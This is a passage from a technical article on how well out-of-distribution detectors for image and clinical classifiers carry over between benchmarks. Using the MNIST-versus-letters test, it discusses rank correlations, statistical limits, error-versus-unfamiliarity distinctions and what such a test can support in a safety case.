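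Mahalanobis distance beat softmax confidence on MNIST but trailed it by 20.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 28.7 on CIFAR-100. Choosing a detector by its MNIST result would therefore have meant using one of the worst available for CIFAR photographs. The deep ensemble was more dependable, beating softmax confidence by 4.6 points on MNIST, 3.7 on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on CIFAR-100. Yang and colleagues did not run it on ImageNet because they lacked the computing power to train networks at that scale.

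The method's assumptions may explain part of the collapse. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, point out that Mahalanobis distance assumes each class's features follow a bell curve with a similar spread, which may not be true in deep networks. Nearest-neighbour distance doesn't assume this, and it performed much better.

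The unusual appearance of the letters and clothing is probably only part of the explanation. In Yang and colleagues' tests on held-out classes, where appearance hardly changes, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance still fell from 89.8% on digits to 42.9% on CIFAR-10. A value below 50% means that it usually rated photographs from the held-out classes as more familiar than those from the training classes.

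### How well do the rankings agree?

A rank correlation measures how well the order of the methods on one training set matches their order on another. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of method $i$, and there are $n$ methods, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders, and close to 0 for unrelated ones. OpenOOD's 2022 results include 13 methods that detect unfamiliar images without retraining the classifier. The squared differences between each method's ranks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 add up to 196, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 196) / (13 × (13² − 1)), or 0.46. More than half of the 196 comes from Mahalanobis distance, which ranks first on MNIST and eleventh on CIFAR-10. The table shows the correlations for the near groups with and without that method.

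| Ranking compared | With CIFAR-10 | With CIFAR-100 | With ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all 13 methods | 0.46 | 0.18 | −0.01 |
| MNIST, without Mahalanobis distance | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, all 13 methods | | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10, without Mahalanobis distance | | 0.39 | 0.47 |

Without Mahalanobis distance, the MNIST ranking matches the CIFAR rankings about as well as the CIFAR rankings match each other. That one method is therefore a large part of the reason for the low correlations with CIFAR in the first row. Even without it, the MNIST ranking is a poor predictor of the ImageNet ranking.

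Poor results on MNIST can be as misleading as good ones. GradNorm, which scores inputs by how sensitive the network's output is to its weights, ranked twelfth on MNIST with an AUROC of 76.6%. On ImageNet it ranked fourth with 75.7%, well above softmax confidence. A researcher who used the letter test to screen out weak methods would have rejected GradNorm.

These correlations are rough. With 13 methods, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.29, so a value at least as far from zero as 0.46 would occur by chance about one time in nine. Yang and colleagues ran each method once, and some neighbouring methods differ by only 0.1 points. Several methods also use the same logits in slightly different ways, so the 13 results aren't independent.

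Yang and colleagues also changed the network with the dataset, using LeNet for MNIST, an 18-layer network for CIFAR and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. We can't tell from their results whether a ranking changed because of the photographs or because of the deeper network.

Results are steadier when the test uses held-out digits instead of letters and clothing. The ranking on held-out digits has a correlation of 0.33 with the ranking on held-out CIFAR-10 classes, 0.43 with CIFAR-100 and 0.50 with Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. None of these correlations is strong, but they don't fall as the photographs become more varied.

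### What changed in version 1.5

Zhang and colleagues dropped MNIST as a training set when they redesigned the comparison for OpenOOD v1.5. They train classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and argue that large datasets matter more than small ones such as MNIST and CIFAR. The OpenOOD software can still run the old test, and its documentation lists notMNIST and Fashion-MNIST as the near out-of-distribution datasets for MNIST.

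The new version also defines "near" more strictly. Zhang and colleagues give every near group at least one unfamiliar set from the same source as the training images. For example, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from the Tiny Images collection. By that standard, EMNIST letters would be a suitable near set for MNIST, but notMNIST would not.

Repeated training changed some of the 2022 results considerably. Over three runs, Mahalanobis distance averaged 84.2% on the near group for CIFAR-10, up from 66.5% in the single run of 2022. It remained weak on CIFAR-100, at 58.7%. Nearest neighbours scored 90.6% on CIFAR-10, almost the same as before, but fell to 71.1% on ImageNet, below softmax confidence at 76.0%. Zhang and colleagues replaced all the unfamiliar images in the near group for ImageNet, which may explain that drop.

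With the new scores, the 2022 MNIST ranking has a correlation of 0.75 with CIFAR-10 and −0.23 with ImageNet. MNIST therefore looks like a better guide to CIFAR-10 than the original figures suggested, but no better a guide to ImageNet. CIFAR-10 isn't a good guide to ImageNet either, since their new rankings have a correlation of only 0.09 for the same 13 methods.

Results also fail to carry over between photograph datasets. Zhang and colleagues found that no method performed best on every dataset. Among methods that need no retraining, ASH, which alters a network's internal signals before computing a score, had the best near-group result on ImageNet, at 78.2%. On CIFAR-10 it scored 75.3%, almost 13 points below softmax confidence. A developer who needs a detector for a particular kind of photograph has to test it on similar photographs.

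Version 1.5 adds a test that resembles showing typeset digits to an MNIST classifier. Its "full-spectrum" setting mixes ordinary photographs with blurred, restyled and newly collected images of the same classes, all of which the detector should accept. On ImageNet, near-group AUROC fell by more than 10 points for most methods, and from 76.0% to 60.8% for softmax confidence. Some of that loss is reasonable, because the classifier labelled only 54% of the mixed images correctly, compared with 76% of the ordinary ones, and its confidence should be lower when it is likely to be wrong. The result still shows that a detector can do well in a standard test but reject many images from the classes in its training data.

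### Digits as easy outliers

The comparison still includes MNIST as a far out-of-distribution set for classifiers trained on CIFAR, alongside house numbers, textures and scenes. Some recent methods detect it almost perfectly. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, report an AUROC of 100.00% for separating MNIST digits from CIFAR-10 photographs and 99.97% for separating them from CIFAR-100. Their detector accepted 0.01% of the digits at a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-100 photographs.

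The same detector scored 95.1% on the near group for CIFAR-10 and 85.5% for CIFAR-100. At the 95% threshold, it accepted 62.5% of the near images for CIFAR-100. Even a much better detector could hardly improve on the digit score, so researchers have to compare methods on harder images. Including an easy set also raises the average. The detector averaged 96.4% on the four far sets for CIFAR-100, but 95.2% without MNIST.

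Networks trained only on CIFAR still have room to improve on the far sets as a group. In Yahiaoui and colleagues' comparison, their own method's best averages were 95.15% for CIFAR-10 and 88.65% for CIFAR-100. Images that look very different to a person aren't always easier for a network to detect. In version 1.5, softmax confidence on CIFAR-100 had a lower AUROC on the far group (77.8%) than on the near group (80.3%).

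Yahiaoui and colleagues' method checks whether an image's features stay within the range seen in training. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-100, they found that adding features from more of the earlier layers raised AUROC on the far group from 83.5% to 90.0% but lowered it on the near group from 79.6% to 77.1%. They explain that earlier layers respond to edges, colours and textures, which hardly differ between the training images and the near group. Printed letters differ from MNIST digits in stroke and layout, so someone who used them to choose the layers could similarly pick a setting that works worse on images closer to the digits.

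### Models that have already seen letters

The near-perfect scores come from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Screenshots and photographs of signs and book covers are common online, so CLIP's training data probably includes many letters and digits. The same is likely true of other models trained on large collections of web images. The letter A is still outside the ten classes of a digit classifier built on such a model, but the model has probably been trained on similar images.

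This matters because CLIP can use what it knows about other things to reject an image. It turns both images and texts into lists of numbers and learns to give matching pairs similar lists. Xu and colleagues compare an image with the names of the familiar classes and with thousands of "negative" texts, which describe other things. Their basic score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_{\text{classes}} e^{\cos(h,\,e_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{\text{classes}} e^{\cos(h,\,e_i)/\tau} + \sum_{\text{negative}} e^{\cos(h,\,e_j)/\tau}}$$

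Here $h$ represents the image, $e_i$ and $e_j$ represent texts, the cosine measures their similarity, and $\tau$ is a temperature. A low score means the negative texts match the image better than the class names do. If one of those texts describes a letter, the model can reject an image of an A by matching it to that text, much as a classifier with an eleventh class for letters would.

Their detector also changes during the test. When it classifies an image as unfamiliar with high confidence, it creates a new negative text from that image and uses the text on later images. In a test with thousands of letters, the early ones could therefore help it reject the rest. The score would then depend partly on the number of letters in the test, and would be less relevant to a system that receives a single letter among thousands of digits.

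The original test was meant to show how a classifier behaves on something it has never learned about. If a model has already seen letters, its success with them doesn't show this. Newly invented symbols would be a better test, although they might still share many strokes with real alphabets. Knowledge of letters is still useful in practice, because a mail-sorting system that recognises an A as a letter can reject it for that reason.

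Pretraining helps more with some kinds of unfamiliar images than with others. Zhang and colleagues compared CLIP with a network trained only on ImageNet and found that CLIP did much better on the far group but had mixed results on the near group. DINOv2, also pretrained on a large image collection, did better than the ImageNet network on both groups when paired with a simple classifier that uses its features.

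### What an AUROC mixes together

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) gives a more general reason why results may not carry over. AUROC depends on both the uncertainty measure and the kind of shift tested. Changes in appearance, new classes, and near and far outliers each differ from the training data in their own way, so a high score on one may mean that the measure is good in general, or only that it suits that kind of shift.

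They also show that the best measure depends on its purpose. One experiment compared measures of disagreement among the members of an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10. Mutual information, which uses all the predicted probabilities, separated CIFAR-100 photographs from CIFAR-10 ones with an AUROC of 86.0%. A simpler measure, which is above zero only when members predict different classes, reached 76.2%. For example, if every network in a digit ensemble predicts 4, with confidences from 0.55 to 0.99, the simpler measure is zero but mutual information is not.

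The order reversed when the measures were used to choose which images a person should label next for further training. On MNIST and other datasets, the networks reached a given accuracy with the fewest labels when the simpler measure was used. Images on which the networks predict different digits are the most useful to label, while differences in confidence about the same digit matter less.

Hofman and colleagues prove that the best order for rejecting uncertain predictions on familiar data depends on how mistakes are penalized. If all mistakes count equally, the system should first reject the images with the lowest averaged confidence, provided that this confidence reflects the real chance of an error. A measure chosen because it separates letters from digits well could therefore be worse at catching misread digits.

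### What the pair is still good for

The digit and letter test is still useful for finding programming errors, because a small network trains quickly and published results show roughly what to expect. If softmax confidence has an AUROC of 15% on notMNIST instead of about 85%, the researcher has probably reversed the sign of the score. A result close to 100% from confidence alone is a reason to check the pixel scaling and colours.

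The test is also useful for teaching. Students can look at the images, train a network, and see that it is highly confident about letters. They can then raise the temperature and watch confidence fall while AUROC hardly changes, or replace the letters with typeset digits to see whether a detector rejects those too.

Because these experiments take little compute, researchers can also repeat them many times and change one factor at a time, which would take a lot of compute with ImageNet. For instance, training small networks with and without batch normalisation and adversarial training, from many random starts, could show whether either explains the gap between the ensemble results of 2016 and 2019.

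## Is low confidence on letters evidence of safe behaviour?

Low confidence on letters is weak evidence of safe behaviour, because several other things must go right before it protects anyone. Consider a machine that reads numeric postcodes one digit at a time and sometimes receives something else. A good test result makes the machine safe only if all of these statements are true:

- The network has low confidence on the letters in the test.
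- It also has low confidence on the other unfamiliar inputs that reach it.
- A threshold turns that low confidence into abstention.
- The person or system that takes over handles the rejected images well.

The letter test measures only whether the network has low confidence on letters. Suppose it has low confidence on 99% of the test letters, but on only 80% of the unfamiliar images it meets in use. The threshold rejects 90% of those low-confidence images, and a clerk deals correctly with 95% of the rejected ones. Because the 99% applies only to the test letters, the share of unfamiliar images that the system catches and handles correctly is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 68%.

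### What 18,724 letters can show

Suppose a network gives no confident answer, meaning none above its threshold, on any of the 18,724 letters in the cleaned part of notMNIST. If its true rate of confident answers on such letters is $p$, and the letters are independent draws, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{18{,}724}$. The highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

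$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/18{,}724} \approx \frac{3}{18{,}724} \approx 0.016\%$$

If the classifier gives no confident answers on the test letters, the upper limit on its rate of confident answers is about 0.016%, or one letter in 6,250. A machine that received a million such letters a year could still accept up to 160 of them as digits. Zero confident answers is unlikely, since some images of the letter I look exactly like a 1. With ten, the upper limit rises to about 0.09%.

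The images are not quite independent, because one font can supply all ten letters. If every font did, the 18,724 images would come from about 1,870 fonts. In the worst case, all the images from a font would pass or fail together, and the limit for a count of zero would be 3 / 1,870, or 0.16%.

More seriously, the limit applies only to letters sampled in the same way as those in the test. Suppose 90% of the unfamiliar images in use are like notMNIST letters and 10% are something else, such as stamps or another script. The test puts no limit on confident answers for the second group, so the overall rate could be as high as about 10%. The limit also doesn't cover smudged digits. It doesn't cover images designed to deceive the network either, because an attacker searches for rare failures that random sampling would almost never find.

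*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) draws the same conclusion about such detectors in general. Developers can measure a detector's false alarms on familiar data and compare the detector with others on particular datasets, but they can't measure the share of all unsuitable inputs it will catch, because nobody has a representative sample of those inputs.

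For some simpler safeguards, we can estimate the share of unsuitable uses they catch. The paper gives the example of a vehicle system approved only for Germany. If half of all unsuitable uses occur outside Germany, and the system detects 99% of those, it catches at least 49.5% of all unsuitable uses. The operator of a postcode reader could also estimate how often mail arrives from countries that use letters in their postcodes.

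### Patients the networks had not seen

*Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) shows how badly uncertainty estimates can fail on realistic unfamiliar inputs. Its networks were trained to predict whether an intensive care patient would die in hospital, using data from the first 48 hours. The data came from two American collections. MIMIC-III supplied 21,139 stays from a Boston hospital, with 13.2% mortality, and eICU supplied 38,072 stays from many hospitals, with 12.5% mortality. Each stay had 588 features, such as the average heart rate over the first quarter of the 48 hours.

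One study of mortality prediction compared an ordinary network with a recalibrated one, Monte Carlo dropout, a variational network and three kinds of ensemble. The variational network predicted mortality with an AUROC of about 62%, and the others with 83% to 85%. The study also included two simple density models, which measure how typical a patient's data are and don't predict mortality.

To imitate corrupted data, Ulmer and colleagues multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient, and repeated this for 100 features. For most of the networks, AUROC fell far below 50% as the factor grew, even though larger errors should be easier to detect. These networks were therefore more certain about the corrupted records than about the intact ones. The theorem of Hein and colleagues describes this overconfidence on ever larger inputs. It did not occur in the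 density models, the variational network or one ensemble trained to keep its members different from each other.

The researchers also removed whole groups of patients, defined by sex, ethnicity, diagnosis or type of admission, from the training data and used them as unfamiliar input. No method, including the density models, reliably detected any group except newborns. Emergency admissions were the most worrying case, because the models could hardly distinguish them from familiar patients and the AUROC for mortality was only 71% to 75% for most models. Part of that drop may come from the experiment's design, since removing emergency patients, who made up 87% of the data, left only about 2,000 stays for training.

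In a last test, the researchers used each collection as unfamiliar input for networks trained on the other. The two collections barely overlapped when plotted together, but most of the networks still failed to tell them apart by uncertainty. A few did better, but only in one direction.

Digit networks may well do better than the medical classifiers Ulmer and colleagues tested, since a letter usually differs more visibly from a digit than an emergency patient does from other patients. Ulmer and colleagues reject new classes as a test for their problem, because a classifier that predicts death or survival is very unlikely to meet a third outcome. Their results are therefore compatible with good scores on letters, but they show that the same methods can fail on other kinds of unfamiliar input.

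Later work on other data has found similar failures. *MOOD* (2026) compared detectors for networks that predict the properties of materials and found that most of the detectors performed close to chance. Even with the best distance-based detector chosen separately for each setting, the average AUROC was 55.3%. The detectors closed at most 37% of the gap between rejecting predictions at random and rejecting exactly the right ones. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), which tested photo classifiers, every ordinary classifier accepted most of the unfamiliar images at a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar ones.

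### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

The hospital study also found that networks trained on one collection predicted mortality in the other with an AUROC of about 87%, at least as well as on their own test patients. A system that rejected all the unfamiliar patients would have discarded useful predictions.

Unfamiliarity and error are different properties, and digits show all four combinations.

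| | Network is right | Network is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A clear MNIST 7, read as a 7 | A careless MNIST 4, read as a 9 |
| Unfamiliar | A typeset 7, read as a 7 | Any letter, or a typeset 7 read as a 1 |

A detector of unfamiliar inputs should reject the bottom row, while a detector of errors should reject the right-hand column. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that safety depends on the column. They define the scope of a network $f$ as the set of inputs that it classifies correctly:

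$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

Here $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer for input $x$. A monitor should reject every input outside the network's scope. This scope varies between networks, so a typeset 7 may be within one digit classifier's scope but not another's, even if both learned from the same digits.

Guérin and colleagues calculated how many classifier errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch. They used two network designs for each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers. The unfamiliar images included new classes, blurred or brightened photographs, and images altered to cause mistakes. With new classes, the detector caught fewer than 93% of all errors in the median experiment, and the rest were mistakes on familiar images. It did worse on the other two kinds, where it also rejected many correct answers. In one example, doubling the brightness of CIFAR-10 photographs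 reduced a network's accuracy from 94% to 80%, so a detector that rejected every brightened photograph would discard four correct answers for each mistake it caught.

The same calculation for MNIST depends on the share of inputs that are letters. Hendrycks and Gimpel's network misread 1.69% of digits. Among 5,000 digits and 5,000 letters, it would misread about 85 digits, so a perfect letter detector would catch 98% of all errors. Among 9,900 digits and 100 letters, it would misread about 167 digits, and the same detector would catch only 37% of errors, because most of them would be misread digits.

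Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that the one that caught the largest share of errors did not catch the largest share of unfamiliar images. They therefore recommend measuring error detection directly, which is easy when the test images have labels. Researchers can still include letters in such a test, as long as they count rejected misreadings of digits as successes and rejected correct readings as failures. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies the same distinction to systems that use cameras to help aircraft land, and describes unfamiliarity as at best a rough proxy for error.

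### Do common detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a more fundamental objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A softmax classifier estimates which of its known labels fits best, not whether the input comes from another source. It can therefore give low confidence to a digit that looks like both a 4 and a 9, and near-certain confidence to a letter D that shares its strokes with a 0.

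They found both problems in classifiers trained on ImageNet. Some ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is correct, and the classifiers were rightly unsure about them. Uncertainty separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. It also separated unfamiliar pictures of striped textures from familiar photographs no better than chance.

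Measuring distance between features instead tests whether the input produces unusual features. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

Even when the features contain the necessary information, a developer may not know which ones to use. For ImageNet classifiers, keeping only the features that best separated familiar images from one unfamiliar set raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. But the features that worked best for one unfamiliar set worsened detection of others. A detector can therefore do well on letters by using features that are useless for detecting a stamp.

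Their argument extends to methods that model the familiar data directly. Suppose familiar inputs are single numbers that follow a bell curve around 0, and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values −2 and 2 are equally rare among familiar inputs, so a density model gives them the same score. But 2 is about seven times as likely to come from the unfamiliar source as from the familiar one, while −2 is about 400 times less likely. What matters is the ratio

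$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar})}{p(x \mid \text{familiar})}$$

and familiar data alone can't supply the top half.

Li and colleagues also criticise disagreement between networks as a signal. More training data leaves less doubt about the right weights, so in the limit the networks stop disagreeing, even on unfamiliar inputs. When they gave a simple Bayesian classifier more training images, it became worse at detecting unfamiliar ones. However, training could change only that classifier's last layer. Raina and Schmah trained whole networks on digits, and their variational network detected notMNIST letters better with 5,000 training digits than with 500, probably because the features also improved. We therefore can't infer from the theoretical limit what happens with the amounts of data that people use.

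### What defenders reply

Unfamiliarity is much more closely tied to error when an input belongs to a new class. Yang, Yu and Desell argue for detection on the grounds that a prediction cannot be right if the true label was never in the training data. Guérin and colleagues accept this, and in their experiments a perfect detector of new classes never rejected a correct answer. Every letter that a digit classifier accepts is an error, so rejecting letters is always useful, though it does not catch misread digits.

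The typeset 7 is also less of a problem under a more careful definition of out-of-distribution detection. In their survey, Yang and colleagues offer one based on detecting inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". The developer of a mail sorter wants it to read printed digits, so a good detector for that machine should accept them. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) likewise treats detecting new classes as a separate goal, and supplies test images that otherwise differ as little as possible from the training images. On this view, a letter detector that doesn't flag a misread digit hasn't failed, because a different safeguard is meant to catch those errors.

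*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) and the full-spectrum setting in OpenOOD v1.5 both test for this. In the 2022 paper, existing methods did much worse on the test because they relied heavily on appearance. The paper also reports that a simple model of low-level image statistics could detect changes of style almost perfectly. So the defenders' definition answers the conceptual objection, but the methods in use often don't meet that definition.

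Li and colleagues agree that a classifier can't correctly label an input from a new class, but they argue that training on known classes doesn't teach it to detect new ones. Very large training sets help, since a network that has learned more features is more likely to have the right ones. Even so, the features of the largest model they tested made more than 5% of the AUROC unattainable on difficult photographs.

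*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a similar gap for other data, including scanned documents and newsgroup posts. Across 19 settings, a classifier given labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs separated them with AUROCs of 87% to 100%. No detector given only familiar examples matched that classifier, although some came fairly close. On one class of scanned documents, for instance, Mahalanobis distance reached 93.7%, compared with 98.5% for the classifier given both.

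Although these results rule out a guarantee of detection, a detector that stops nine in ten letters is still useful in a mail sorter. It may not stop the same share of other non-digit inputs.

### Choosing a threshold without knowing what will come

A high AUROC shows that a good threshold exists, but the developer still has to find it. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, 2024) tested how well a threshold can be chosen when the developer doesn't know which problem will occur. They paired each of 24 detectors with nine kinds of problem, including new classes, blur and deliberate attacks. For each of the 216 combinations, they chose the threshold using familiar images alone, familiar images plus examples of the problem the detector would face, familiar images plus examples of the other eight problems, or all of these together.

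They aimed to reject wrong answers and accept correct ones. One of their measures was

$$\sqrt{\text{share of errors rejected} \times \text{share of correct answers accepted}}$$

A threshold that rejects 80% of the errors and accepts 95% of the correct answers scores 0.87, while one that rejects everything scores 0.

Thresholds worked best when they were chosen with examples of the problem the classifier would later face. Adding examples of the eight other problems was no better overall than using familiar images alone, apparently because the varied mixture made right and wrong answers harder to separate. Dang and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations, which often assumed the problem was known in advance, may not represent real use.

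A developer who sets the confidence threshold on some notMNIST letters and tests it on others knows in advance what kind of unfamiliar input the classifier will face. The same threshold may work less well for a stamp or a smudge. Setting the threshold using only digits avoids that bias, but a good digit classifier makes too few errors to tune it well.

### After the system abstains

When a classifier abstains, a person or another part of the system still has to decide what to do. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* lists two common fallbacks: calling a human operator or switching to a safe mode with reduced performance. It also notes that most research examines how unfamiliar data affects the network, but not how that effect carries through to the rest of the system.

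The fallback can fail even if the detector works as intended. If a machine reads 100,000 digits an hour and rejects 5% of them, clerks receive 5,000 images an hour. If they can check only 2,000, the mail piles up or someone loosens the threshold. According to the same review, too many false alarms slow a system down and make its operators distrust it. A robot has less time than a mail sorter, and a slow detector can use up the time the robot needs to react.

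The review also criticises researchers who treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. A system that works 99% of the time may still cause serious harm in the other 1%, depending on the consequences of its errors. A classifier would get the same score on the letter test whether it was used to read postcodes, where a mistake usually delays a parcel, or drug doses, where a mistake can kill someone.

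### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

The claim that a network "knows when it does not know" means that it gives low confidence on every kind of unfamiliar input. Thousands of letters classified with low confidence are consistent with this claim but don't prove it, and a single clear letter classified as a digit with 99% confidence is a counterexample.

The more easily an unsafe network could pass the letter test, the weaker a pass is as evidence of safety. As an invented example, suppose half of all candidate networks are safe, and that 95% of safe networks and 60% of unsafe ones pass. A pass then raises the probability that a network is safe from 50% to 61%, while a failure lowers it to 11%. If 90% of unsafe networks could pass, perhaps because heavy ink is enough to lower their confidence, a pass would raise the probability only to 51%.

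A failure still needs checking, because the letter may be an I that anyone would read as a 1, or the test itself may be faulty. Balachandran found an AUROC of 32.6%, far worse than chance, for a detector of unfamiliar documents. The class treated as unfamiliar was memos, which were in the training data. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the network, the AUROC was 91.1%. With notMNIST, inverted or wrongly scaled pixels could produce a similar false alarm.

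A system may still be safe even if its network fails by giving letters high confidence. That confidence may still be lower than on digits, so a strict threshold could separate them. The machine may also have another safeguard, such as a check that the postcode matches the town. But the failure does show that nobody should take the network's confidence at face value, and that the system's safety has to come from something else.

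### A claim that the test can support

Developers of safety-critical systems often present their evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The letter test could support one narrow claim in it. If ten of the 18,724 letters passed the threshold, the claim might read as follows:

With these weights, this preprocessing and a threshold fixed before the test, the network accepts 95% of MNIST test digits. With 95% statistical confidence, it accepts at most 0.09% of capital letters A to J drawn independently from the same source as the test letters.

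The developer would need separate evidence about misread digits, handwritten letters, other unfamiliar inputs and the clerks who receive the rejected images. Anyone who retrains the network or changes the threshold has to run the test again before relying on the claim.
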